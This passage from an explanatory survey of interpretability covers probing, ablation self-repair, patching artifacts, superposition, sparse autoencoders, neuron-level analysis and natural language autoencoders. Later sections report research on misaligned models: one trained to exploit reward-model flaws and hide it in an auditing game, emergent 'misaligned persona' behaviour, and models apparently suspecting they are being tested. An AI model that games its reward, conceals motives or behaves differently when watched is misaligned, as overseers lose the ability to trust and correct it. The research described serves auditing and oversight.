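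The board explains only part of how the network chooses its moves. From about the middle of the game, the network often has the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where a probe can read the full board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it uses a second, simpler method when few squares are empty. The network still uses the board in these positions, since editing its internal board in 1,000 late positions left an average of only 0.112 errors. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the work to seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and reports further evidence that such models learn the board.

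### Other parts may compensate

In one example, Li and colleagues edited a single layer, but the next layer restored the original disc because it also takes in information from earlier moves that the edit hadn't changed. They had to repeat the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards.

Language models show a similar effect after ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers remove one attention layer, another can contribute more. The damage to the output then understates what the removed layer did, which the paper raises as a problem for studies like that of Morcos and colleagues. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) removed single attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, and found that this compensation is widespread but imperfect and noisy.

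One remedy is to look for the substitutes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first removes the main set of heads, S, and then looks for heads that have become more important. In the network with a copied h₂, this would find h₃, because ablating h₃ has no effect while h₂ works and an effect of 2 once h₂ is gone. To check its candidates, the paper measures

repair(u | S) = m(ablate S) − m(ablate S, freeze u)

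where freezing holds head u at its original activation. If u had been compensating, freezing it makes the result worse. The increase in importance agreed in direction with the measured repair in 11 of 12 tests.

Some apparent repair may come from weaker suppression of the answer rather than from a substitute for the removed part. Networks contain parts that suppress the answer, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that these are already active before the ablation. When researchers remove support for the answer, the suppression weakens too, so the output falls by less than expected. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates this effect from the response of other parts in GPT-2 XL. After the removal of ten heads that retrieve information, the total repair was 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, about a third, and the response of other parts for 0.51, which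 leaves about 0.14 for the final rescaling step.

### Interventions can produce unnatural activations

Patching can also create combinations of activations that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a short proof of this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a circle of radius r around the origin, which includes the points (r, 0) and (0, r). Replacing the first coordinate of (0, r) with that of (r, 0) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. They also tested three common intervention methods on real models and found that all three shifted activations away from the natural ones.

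The shift may be harmless. In the counting network, moving the activations along (2, 1) has no effect on the output, however far they go. But it can also switch on a pathway that is normally silent. Add a later unit to the original counting network:

k = relu(2h₂ − h₁)

y = h₁ − 2h₂ + k

For all four inputs k is 0, so the outputs don't change. Patching h₂ from (1, 1) into (0, 1) again makes both h₁ and h₂ equal to 1, which sets k to 1. The output is then 0, the same as the source's, so recovery is 1. h₂ alone seems to carry the difference between the two inputs, but h₁ also differs, and the result depends on k, which is never active without the patch.

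Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such silent pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, so that they knew which interventions relied on them. The distance between patched and natural activations didn't identify the interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway. In a task about "he" and "she", these false successes were, if anything, closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. A test that worked better forces each later neuron back into the range it has in normal runs with the same answer and measures how much of the decision disappears. When a pathway drove single neurons outside their normal range, this test ranked the false successes above the genuine ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00.

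In the unmodified models, the test flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions, which is reassuring for ordinary patching on these tasks. But it detected no more than 2.6% of false successes when the planted pathway used unusual combinations of neuron activations that were each within their normal range.

Methods that search for a direction need more caution. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching produces the source's answer. In the "he" and "she" task, when planted pathways drove neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the method's successes relied mainly on those pathways. Liu and Chen also ran the search in unmodified models and barred it from the most obvious directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on a task about singular and plural verbs then depended on neurons outside their normal range. They call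 these 49 cases only candidates, because nobody knows the model's true mechanism and compensation could distort the test.

### The result depends on the inputs

Patching can reveal only the effects of activations that differ between the two inputs. In the counting network, (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same hidden activations, so patching between them changes nothing and every unit seems irrelevant. Patching h₂ from (1, 1) into (0, 0) changes the output from 0 to −2, but recovery is undefined because both inputs have the same normal output. With "The parents" and "The parent", a part that makes the model predict a verb, whether singular or plural, would behave the same way in both runs, so patching would not show that the part is necessary.

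Using several kinds of pair helps, and so does choosing the units without pairs. Arora and colleagues tried choosing them without pairs, by estimating each neuron's effect relative to an activation of zero. Their main findings held, though they still used pairs to score the circuits.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes a check for sensitivity to wording. Researchers rephrase an input several times without changing its meaning and measure the effect s of the same intervention on each version:

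consistency = 1 − Var(s) / mean(s²)

They then average this over inputs. If the effect is the same for every wording, the score is 1. If an ablation lowers the logit difference by 2 in one wording and by 0 in another, the variance is 1 and the mean square is 2, so the score is 0.5. Testing only one of these wordings could have led to the conclusion that the unit was important or that it did nothing, depending on which was used.

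## Does one unit stand for one thing?

Interventions can show that a network relies on a unit for one task, but the same unit may have another role on other inputs. Describing a network unit by unit is practical only if most units have a single role or a few related ones. For several years, most researchers assumed that units in language models have many unrelated roles, and built tools to describe the models in terms of something other than units. In 2026, several groups reopened the question.

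### Local and distributed codes

In a local code, each thing has its own unit. The network that learned two family trees had a local code at its input, with a separate unit for each of the 24 people. Neuroscientists call the extreme case a grandmother cell, a neuron that responds only to one's grandmother.

In a distributed code, each thing corresponds to a pattern over several units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. The same network's six hidden units represented people this way. One of these units distinguished English from Italian people, so the layer was distributed for people but close to local for nationality. Whether a code counts as local depends on what one asks about.

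Distributed codes need fewer units than local ones. If each unit is either on or off, n units can form 2ⁿ patterns, so five are enough to give each of 24 people a different pattern. But such a dense code can't represent two people at once. If one person's pattern is (1, 0, 0) and another's is (0, 1, 0), combining them gives (1, 1, 0), which may belong to a third person. A local code avoids this problem because each person has a separate unit, and two units can be on together.

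Superposition is a compromise between the two. The layer gives each feature its own direction, but there are more features than units, so the directions can't all be at right angles to each other. Knauer and Rodner point out that if they had to be, a layer couldn't represent more independent concepts than it has neurons.

### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer with two units has to store three features: whether a picture contains a dog (x₁), a car (x₂) or a tree (x₃). Each feature is 0 or 1. We can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

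d₁ = (1, 0)

d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The hidden activations are the sum of the active directions, h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃. To recover feature i, a later unit takes the dot product dᵢ · h. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others, so the result is xᵢ minus half the sum of the other two features. ReLU then sets any negative result to zero.

| picture contains | (h₁, h₂) | read back | after relu |
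|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| car | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| dog and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network reconstructs a single active feature perfectly. When two features are active at once, it reconstructs each at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. Neither unit has a simple meaning. h₁ is positive for dogs and negative for cars and trees, while h₂ is positive for cars and negative for trees.

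This arrangement works well if features are sparse, meaning rarely active. Suppose each is active with probability p, independently of the others. The average squared error, summed over the three features, is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to give the dog and the car a unit each and always guess p for the tree, which has an error of p(1 − p). When p is 0.01, superposition has an error of about 0.00015, and the alternative has an error of 0.0099, about 65 times as much. The two errors are equal when p is one third, and superposition is worse when p is higher.

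In 2022, researchers at Anthropic trained toy networks on tasks of this kind. When features were common, the networks kept as many as they had units for and dropped the rest. When features were rare, the networks stored extra ones in overlapping directions, often at regular angles such as those of a triangle or pentagon. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a 2023 explainer, describes the pentagon, in which two neurons hold five concepts. With so few neurons, concepts are easier to confuse, and "dog" and "heart" together might be read as "apple". In a layer of 1,000 units, two random directions typically have a dot product of only about 0.03 in size, so a few active features interfere very little with one another.

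People often treat superposition as another word for polysemanticity, the tendency of single units to respond to several unrelated things. But a unit can be polysemantic without any superposition, and *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways. The simplest is a rotation. Let

h₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

h₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

Both units respond to both features, yet there are only two features, and (h₁ + h₂)/√2 equals x₁ exactly. A unit that responds to both dogs and cars therefore doesn't show that the network has more features to represent than units.

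Superposition also assumes that features are directions and that their activations add up. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* separates this assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, from the claim that there are more features than dimensions. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) tested whether representations add up, using photographs of two pets alone and together. The network's representation of the joint picture resembled the sum of the separate ones more than either alone. This held across ten such examples, but not for the raw pixels.

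*The world inside neural networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a neural network that models a car in a valley. Moving the activations in a straight line from those for one car position to those for another passed through states that produced garbled output, and sometimes the car jumped to an unrelated place. The model seems to have stored the car's position, a single number, along a curve.

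### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer does store features in superposition, researchers need to find the directions, and they usually don't know in advance what the features are. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a set of directions from the activations alone. Its encoder turns a layer's activations h into a longer list f of feature activations, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from f:

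f = relu(W_enc(h − b) + c)

ĥ = W_dec f + b

Training adjusts both sets of weights, and the biases b and c, to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, and a larger λ makes fewer features active at a time. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one learned feature. The columns have a fixed length, since otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging W_dec. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest feature activations.

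For the three features above, an autoencoder could use d₁, d₂ and d₃ as both encoder rows and decoder columns, with no biases. When only a dog is present, f = (1, 0, 0), and the decoder reconstructs (1, 0) exactly.

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) applied the method to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. A person scored samples of neurons and learned features for interpretability, out of 14. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied autoencoders to an image model, where they split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts and revealed curve detectors that were missing among the individual neurons.

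Learned features can also control a model's behaviour. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o to give wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank. Using an autoencoder, the researchers found several features that had become more active, which they called "misaligned persona" features. Steering the model toward one of these features made such answers more common, and steering it away suppressed them.

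### What the autoencoder gets wrong

Reconstruction is never perfect. With the three directions above, a dog and a car together give f = (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the decoder returns a vector half as long as h. In real models, the part of h that the decoder does not rebuild becomes an error term, a list of numbers with no description. A circuit made of features may depend on this error term.

A common score makes this error look small. Researchers put the reconstruction ĥ in place of h, let the language model run on and measure its loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct next token. They then report

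loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

where L_zero is the loss with the layer set to zero. Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's shortform*, objects that this number can't be interpreted without knowing the original loss and the zero baseline. Suppose the three losses are 12 with zeros, 2.5 with the autoencoder and 2 for the intact model. The score is 95%, but a rise of 0.5 means that the typical probability of the correct token has fallen by about 40%. Bushnaq adds that an autoencoder might capture half the features, or even a tenth, and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit.

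An autoencoder may learn the wrong features even if it reconstructs the activations without error. Suppose it has room for six features, with directions 60 degrees apart, and computes each as relu(2d · h − 1). Three of them match the dog, the car and the tree. The other three match pairs of objects, since the activations for "dog and car", for example, point exactly opposite to those for "tree". Every picture with one or two of the objects then activates a single learned feature at strength 1, and the autoencoder reconstructs the activations without error. This version scores better on the training measure than the one with three features, but the network that produced the activations had no separate feature for "dog and car".

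Larger autoencoders tend to break a general feature into specific ones, for instance "dog" into breeds. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it makes the list of features depend on the autoencoder size they chose. Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose an autoencoder has learned one feature for "begins with S" and another for the word "snake". Training penalizes activating both features more than activating one, so it can build the information about the first letter into the "snake" feature and leave the "begins with S" feature off whenever "snake" appears. The "begins with S" feature then works for most words but has arbitrary exceptions. Arora and colleagues point out that splitting and absorption bring back the polysemanticity that autoencoders were supposed to remove.

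Autoencoders can also produce readable features from networks that have learned nothing. Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) trained them on transformers with random weights, and automatic descriptions of the resulting features scored about as well as those for trained transformers. This can happen because a random network still gives similar activations to similar text, which is also why Hewitt and Liang's probe could predict parts of speech from untrained layers. So finding readable features in a model doesn't show that it learned to compute with them.

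The practical value of autoencoders depends on how they compare with simpler methods. Arora and colleagues cite two studies from 2025, by Kantamneni and by Wu, in which methods trained on labelled examples often beat autoencoders. In Wu's tests, asking for a topic in the prompt steered a model better than activating the corresponding feature. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a layman's survey, also describes disappointing results: teams that mapped the same model got different results, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

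### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Researchers had accepted these faults because they thought ordinary neurons were worse. Arora and colleagues tested this belief by studying how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. Their circuits of about 200 MLP neurons, described in the previous section, were as small and as faithful as circuits made of autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had favoured the features, and two changes account for the new result.

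The first change is in which numbers count as neurons. Earlier work used the entries of an MLP block's output, W₂f(W₁r + b₁) + b₂. Arora and colleagues used the entries of f(W₁r + b₁), before W₂ mixes them. Unlike the outputs, these activations have a privileged basis. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

In Llama and most other recent models, these neurons have an extra part called a gate:

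a = SiLU(g) · u

Here g and u are two weighted sums of the residual stream. SiLU(g) = g · σ(g), where σ is the sigmoid, is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Since u can have either sign, such a neuron can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others.

The second change is in how researchers pick the neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has more than 450,000, so they estimate each neuron's effect from gradients instead of ablating neurons one by one. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value on one sentence ("The parent") to its value on the other ("The parents"). It averages the gradient of the logit difference over the steps and multiplies that average by the total change in the activation. Ten steps take ten backward passes, and the estimates are noisy in deep networks. Circuits of neurons chosen this way still had to be somewhat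 larger than circuits of autoencoder features.

The replacement, RelP, needs one backward pass. During that pass it holds constant the value of σ(g) in each neuron, the attention weights and the factor by which the network rescales the stream. It also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities. For the product 2 × 3 = 6, gradient times value gives 6 for each factor, or 12 in total. Halving gives each factor 3, so the credits add up to 6. RelP affects only the choice of neurons, and Arora and colleagues tested the chosen circuits in the unmodified model. RelP closed the remaining gap, partly because it improved the autoencoder circuits only slightly.

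They also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", for which RelP selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 of these that had meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied the activations in each group by a constant. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state, and intervening on five of the six groups changed its top answer. Intervening on just one "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

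A small circuit for one task doesn't show that each of its neurons has a single meaning, because a neuron may do something else on other text. The 23 neurons were also a hand-picked minority, and Arora and colleagues admit that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines what learned features add to individual neurons. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input. Many of the transcoder's features were copies of single neurons, with nearly the same directions and activations. The remaining features changed when training started from a different random seed, so they are less certain to belong to the model. But they included many interpretable concepts that no single neuron captured.

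Designers can also build networks whose neurons are easier to describe. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) lets only the most active neurons in each group pass on their values. A language model wrote descriptions of 100 random neurons and used them to predict which of 20 new excerpts activated each one. It was right 86.6% of the time. This is 43% higher than the score for an ordinary transformer with the same loss, which implies about 61% for the ordinary one. Random guessing would give 50%, since half of the excerpts activated the neuron. One neuron in the sparse network responded to planning verbs and another to the moral at the end of a story.

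### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in the image classifier InceptionV1. It responded to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, and researchers cited it for years as evidence that networks pack unrelated things together. One of them, Nick Cammarata, has since changed his mind. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published at Goodfire on 15 October 2026 and later revised, argues that the neuron detects a V shape.

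IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the unit also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* lists pool tables among the things that excite it, and a dobermann's face and a snail's shell among those that don't. These extra cases matter because an imaginative person can find something in common between almost any two pictures. "V shape" is a better description than "cats and cars" if it predicts the unit's response to pictures that weren't used to come up with the description.

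Cammarata also reinterprets the example that introduced superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a car neuron in InceptionV1 whose outgoing connections led to several dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons for later units to read back with dot products, as in the three-feature example. Cammarata now says that no later unit reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

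He blames InceptionV1's design for its messy late layers. In a version with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, he judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. Smaller ones had one neuron for cars in general, and larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. If lack of space caused superposition, neurons in the small networks should have responded to mixtures of unrelated things.

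He proposes "recursive generalization" to explain neurons that still seem to have several meanings. In this account, a neuron adds related meanings during training, as a branch grows side branches. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last meanings would call them unrelated.

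### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata gives a preliminary estimate for the language model Qwen3-32B, treating the positive and negative activations of a neuron as separate "poles". A gated neuron that responds to one thing when positive and another when negative therefore has two poles with one job each. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand 2 to 4%. He calls these figures a rough pointer and warns that they depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing.

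He contrasts this with OpenAI's 2023 project to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL automatically, in which about 1.7% counted as interpretable. The two percentages measure different things. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* explains that the older figure comes from 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons whose short descriptions captured more than half of the variance in their activations, which requires a correlation of about 0.71 between predicted and actual activations. The newer figure counts poles instead of whole neurons, in a different and much larger model, and a pole qualifies if its activations have one main theme. A neuron can have an obvious theme and still fail the older test if its description doesn't predict how strongly it responds to each token.

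Hindustan Times reports a comparison that at least keeps the model the same. Using modern tools, Cammarata judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning, with a sampling error of about 4 percentage points. Newer models therefore can't explain most of the change. Better tools and a more lenient standard both could, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between them.

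Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. It groups a neuron's activations by the earlier neurons that cause them and the later neurons that use them, so the grouping depends on the network's own computation rather than on whether the texts seem similar to a person. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, or experts. Most neurons had one group of activations, or one that accounted for nearly all of their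 effect, but some were still polysemantic.

It also tested written descriptions of the neurons. A language model given only the description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy contrast, though, because a slightly too broad description would still pass. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.

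Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the token "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs seem to mix computer security with religion, but its output is the same in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. It could still contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions.

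Even if most neurons have one main job, the number active on each token may be a problem. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the chosen experts, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), counted the neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. The little-known group did not test the 90% estimate in this reply but plans to do so next.

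According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that descriptions of individual neurons could miss what they do in combination. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a dangerous plan only when a neuron for socks is also active. In the counting network, "counts the ones" and "detects when both inputs are on" describe the two units exactly, but neither description shows that the network computes exclusive-or. With 286,000 neurons active on a token, there are about 41 billion possible pairs.

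## Can a language model describe hidden activations in words?

Hundreds of thousands of neurons are active on a single token, too many for anyone to combine their separate descriptions by hand. Several groups have therefore trained language models to describe all the activations at once. When GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2 XL, it read many text excerpts for each neuron and summarized what that neuron responded to. The newer methods describe a single activation vector, taken from one token of one text. The describing model receives the vector but not the text it came from.

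The vector usually comes from the residual stream, so it has the same length as the embeddings that represent tokens at the network's input. If the describing model is a copy of the network under study (the target model), a program can replace one token's embedding with the vector. The copy then processes the vector together with the words of an instruction or question. The copy usually needs extra training first, because it has never received a vector from a middle layer as input.

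### Answering questions about activations

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a decoder to answer open-ended questions about activations. Their method has four steps:

1. Give the target model a control prompt that establishes some property, such as a persona or a goal.
2. Record its activations as it processes the prompt.
3. Have another language model write questions and answers about that property.
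4. Train the decoder to give the right answer from the activations and the question.

In one training example, a user asks the model to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The example pairs the question of how the assistant engages the user with an answer that mentions paradoxes and quantum mechanics. On tasks with known answers, such as uncovering a hidden system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see), the decoder did better than competing probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists generalisation beyond the training data as a difficulty.

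*Activation Oracles* (2025) broadened the training data to produce general-purpose decoders. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the usual recipe combines the LatentQA data with yes-or-no classification tasks and with predicting the tokens before or after the recorded activations. Training on token prediction makes the results harder to interpret, because an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that, just as a powerful probe can work out a property that the network never computed. For example, when asked whether the model suspects a user of lying, the oracle may recover the user's words and answer based on whether they seem false, rather than on what the model had inferred.

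The question can also distort an oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that simply rewording the question shifted their own oracles' scores by about 10%. When they asked why a model had given a particular answer to a question about electronic locks, one oracle confidently gave a made-up reason about memorable brand names. Training an oracle on questions also requires cases where researchers already know the answer.

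### The natural language autoencoder

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, wanted a method that needs no known answers. Their natural language autoencoder, or NLA, works like a sparse autoencoder with a written text in place of the list of features. It has two parts, both made from copies of the target model:

- The verbalizer receives an activation vector h and writes a text z of four or five short passages.
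- The reconstructor reads only z and outputs a vector ĥ. It keeps the target model's layers up to the one that produced h, and a final linear step turns its own activation at the last token into ĥ.

A program first scales every activation vector to length 1. The two parts then train together to make the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² small. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The verbalizer writes several texts for the same h.
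2. The reconstructor turns each text into a vector, and the text earns the reward −‖h − ĥ‖².
3. The verbalizer changes so that texts with higher rewards become more likely. If three texts earn −0.4, −0.5 and −0.6, it becomes more likely to write the first and less likely to write the last.
4. The reconstructor changes by ordinary gradient descent, to bring its outputs closer to h.

The verbalizer needs rewards because it picks its words at random from a list of probabilities, and gradients can't pass through that choice.

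This objective does not require the text to make sense to a person, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict the next token. The verbalizer learns to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the lists. During later training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's choice of words close to what it was after the warm start. The English is readable because of the warm start and the penalty, and its content starts out as Claude's guess about what a model might be computing.

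The measure of success is R², the share of variance explained, which Lampinen and colleagues used to compare easy and hard features. R² was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

Researchers can also edit the text and check whether the model's output changes. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's text repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the scaled difference between the two vectors to the model's activations at that point. The model switched to a rhyme such as "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

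### Auditing, invented details and cost

The main practical test was an auditing game. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the reward model, the program that scores its answers in training, and to hide this. Its habits included putting chocolate into recipes. An auditor, also a language model, had to find the single motive behind such habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with an NLA succeeded 12 to 15% of the time without access to the data that had instilled the motive. Auditors without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

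That is a clear gain, though auditors with an NLA still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the altered model, which had been trained on invented documents about flaws in reward models, so some of what it wrote may have come from its own weights and not from the activation vector. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the reward model. When auditors could search the documents from the model's first training stage, they did well by searching alone, and the NLA didn't help.

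NLAs often invent details. In the couplet experiment, one text quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the input. Another named a Korean chronicle when the input was about Korean historical records but didn't mention that one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. They advise reading for themes and checking important findings by another method. This worked well when early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's texts mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

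The method takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, raising the variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbalizer then writes about 500 tokens for each activation vector, so covering every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

### Identifying without describing

Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that the text is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue this roughly as follows:

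1. A text earns its reward by leading the reconstructor to the right activation vector.
2. For this it has to distinguish that vector from others, but it doesn't have to describe correctly what the vector does in the network.
3. A false statement about the vector's role therefore costs nothing if it leaves the reconstruction unchanged.
4. So a good reconstruction is no evidence that such statements are true.

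The counting network for exclusive-or shows that a text can give a perfect reconstruction and still contain a false statement. For the input (1, 1), the network's hidden activations are (2, 1) and its output is 0. Suppose the text is "both inputs are on, so the network will output 1". A reconstructor can return (2, 1) exactly from the first half alone, even though the second half is false. The false statement can also be about the input. The network has the same hidden activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so "only the first input is on" gives a perfect reconstruction for both, although it is false for (0, 1).

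In the rabbit experiment, changing a word in the text changed the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld argue that this does not answer the objection, because the new word only led the reconstructor to produce a different vector. The evidence about what that vector does came from adding it to the model and watching the output, which is an ordinary intervention. They propose checking a sample of the statements about a vector's role in this way and marking the rest as hypotheses.

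Their objection matters most when the texts can't be checked another way, as when they describe what a model believes. Anthropic reports that NLA texts showed signs of the model suspecting a test on 26% of problems from a programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower this measure, as one would expect if the texts were right. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the measure would also fall if the vector only encoded how artificial a prompt looks.

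### How often are the texts wrong?

The argument shows that errors can go unpenalized, but not how common they are. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured their frequency in the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic released. A language model split each explanation into separate claims and checked them against the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted.

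A text can be wrong in most of its details and still contain enough clues to pick out the source. In another test of the same texts, a language model given only the NLA's text picked the real continuation out of ten at least 96.6% of the time.

Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate in their Claude models. Neither study found that better reconstruction reduced false claims. There was some reason to expect that it would, because removing a true claim from a text hurt the reconstruction more, on average, than removing a false one, though this difference was noisy.

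In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on 40 conversations. The reconstructor turned each candidate text into a vector, and the test selected the text whose vector was closest in direction to the real activation. It selected the right text in all 320 comparisons with texts about other conversations, but in only 60.2% of comparisons with copies that had one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The 60.2% figure comes from 35 conversations, and its 95% interval, from 47% to 73%, includes chance.

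Changing one claim in the text increased the reconstruction's angular error by 0.06 degrees on average. Lightly rewording the text without changing its meaning increased the error by 1.78 degrees, and using the text for another conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees. The reconstruction was therefore less accurate with a true text in new words than with a false one in nearly the same words.

However, Denamganaï assumes that the verbalizer's original text is true. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from a released NLA for the same model were unsupported or contradicted, so both versions may have been false in many pairs. If so, there would be no reason for even an ideal reconstructor to favor the original in those pairs.

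*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) gives a further reason for invented details. Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims by a Qwen2.5-7B NLA with false ones, and only about 2% of the replacements noticeably affected the reconstruction. This is a lower bound, because the test misses many claims that do matter. But probes also recovered specific facts from the activations about three times less accurately than the general topic, so the verbalizer may often have written details that the activations didn't contain.

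All these measurements concern claims about the input text, which anyone can check. They confirm that a description can allow good reconstruction of an activation and still contain false claims. Nobody has measured an error rate for claims about what a model plans or believes.

### Rewarding more than one best guess

Lek and colleagues also tried to improve the reward. The usual reconstructor outputs a single vector, so a text may get no reward for true information. Suppose h is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the text is "horizontal", which is correct and rules out half of the possibilities. If the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), its squared error is 0 or 4, which averages 2, the same as the average error of that guess without the text. In general, for vectors of length 1, the best achievable average error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of the vectors that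 remain possible given the text. Here μ is zero with or without the text.

Their version, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a second clue, a noisy copy of the activation vector:

x = a·h + b·ε

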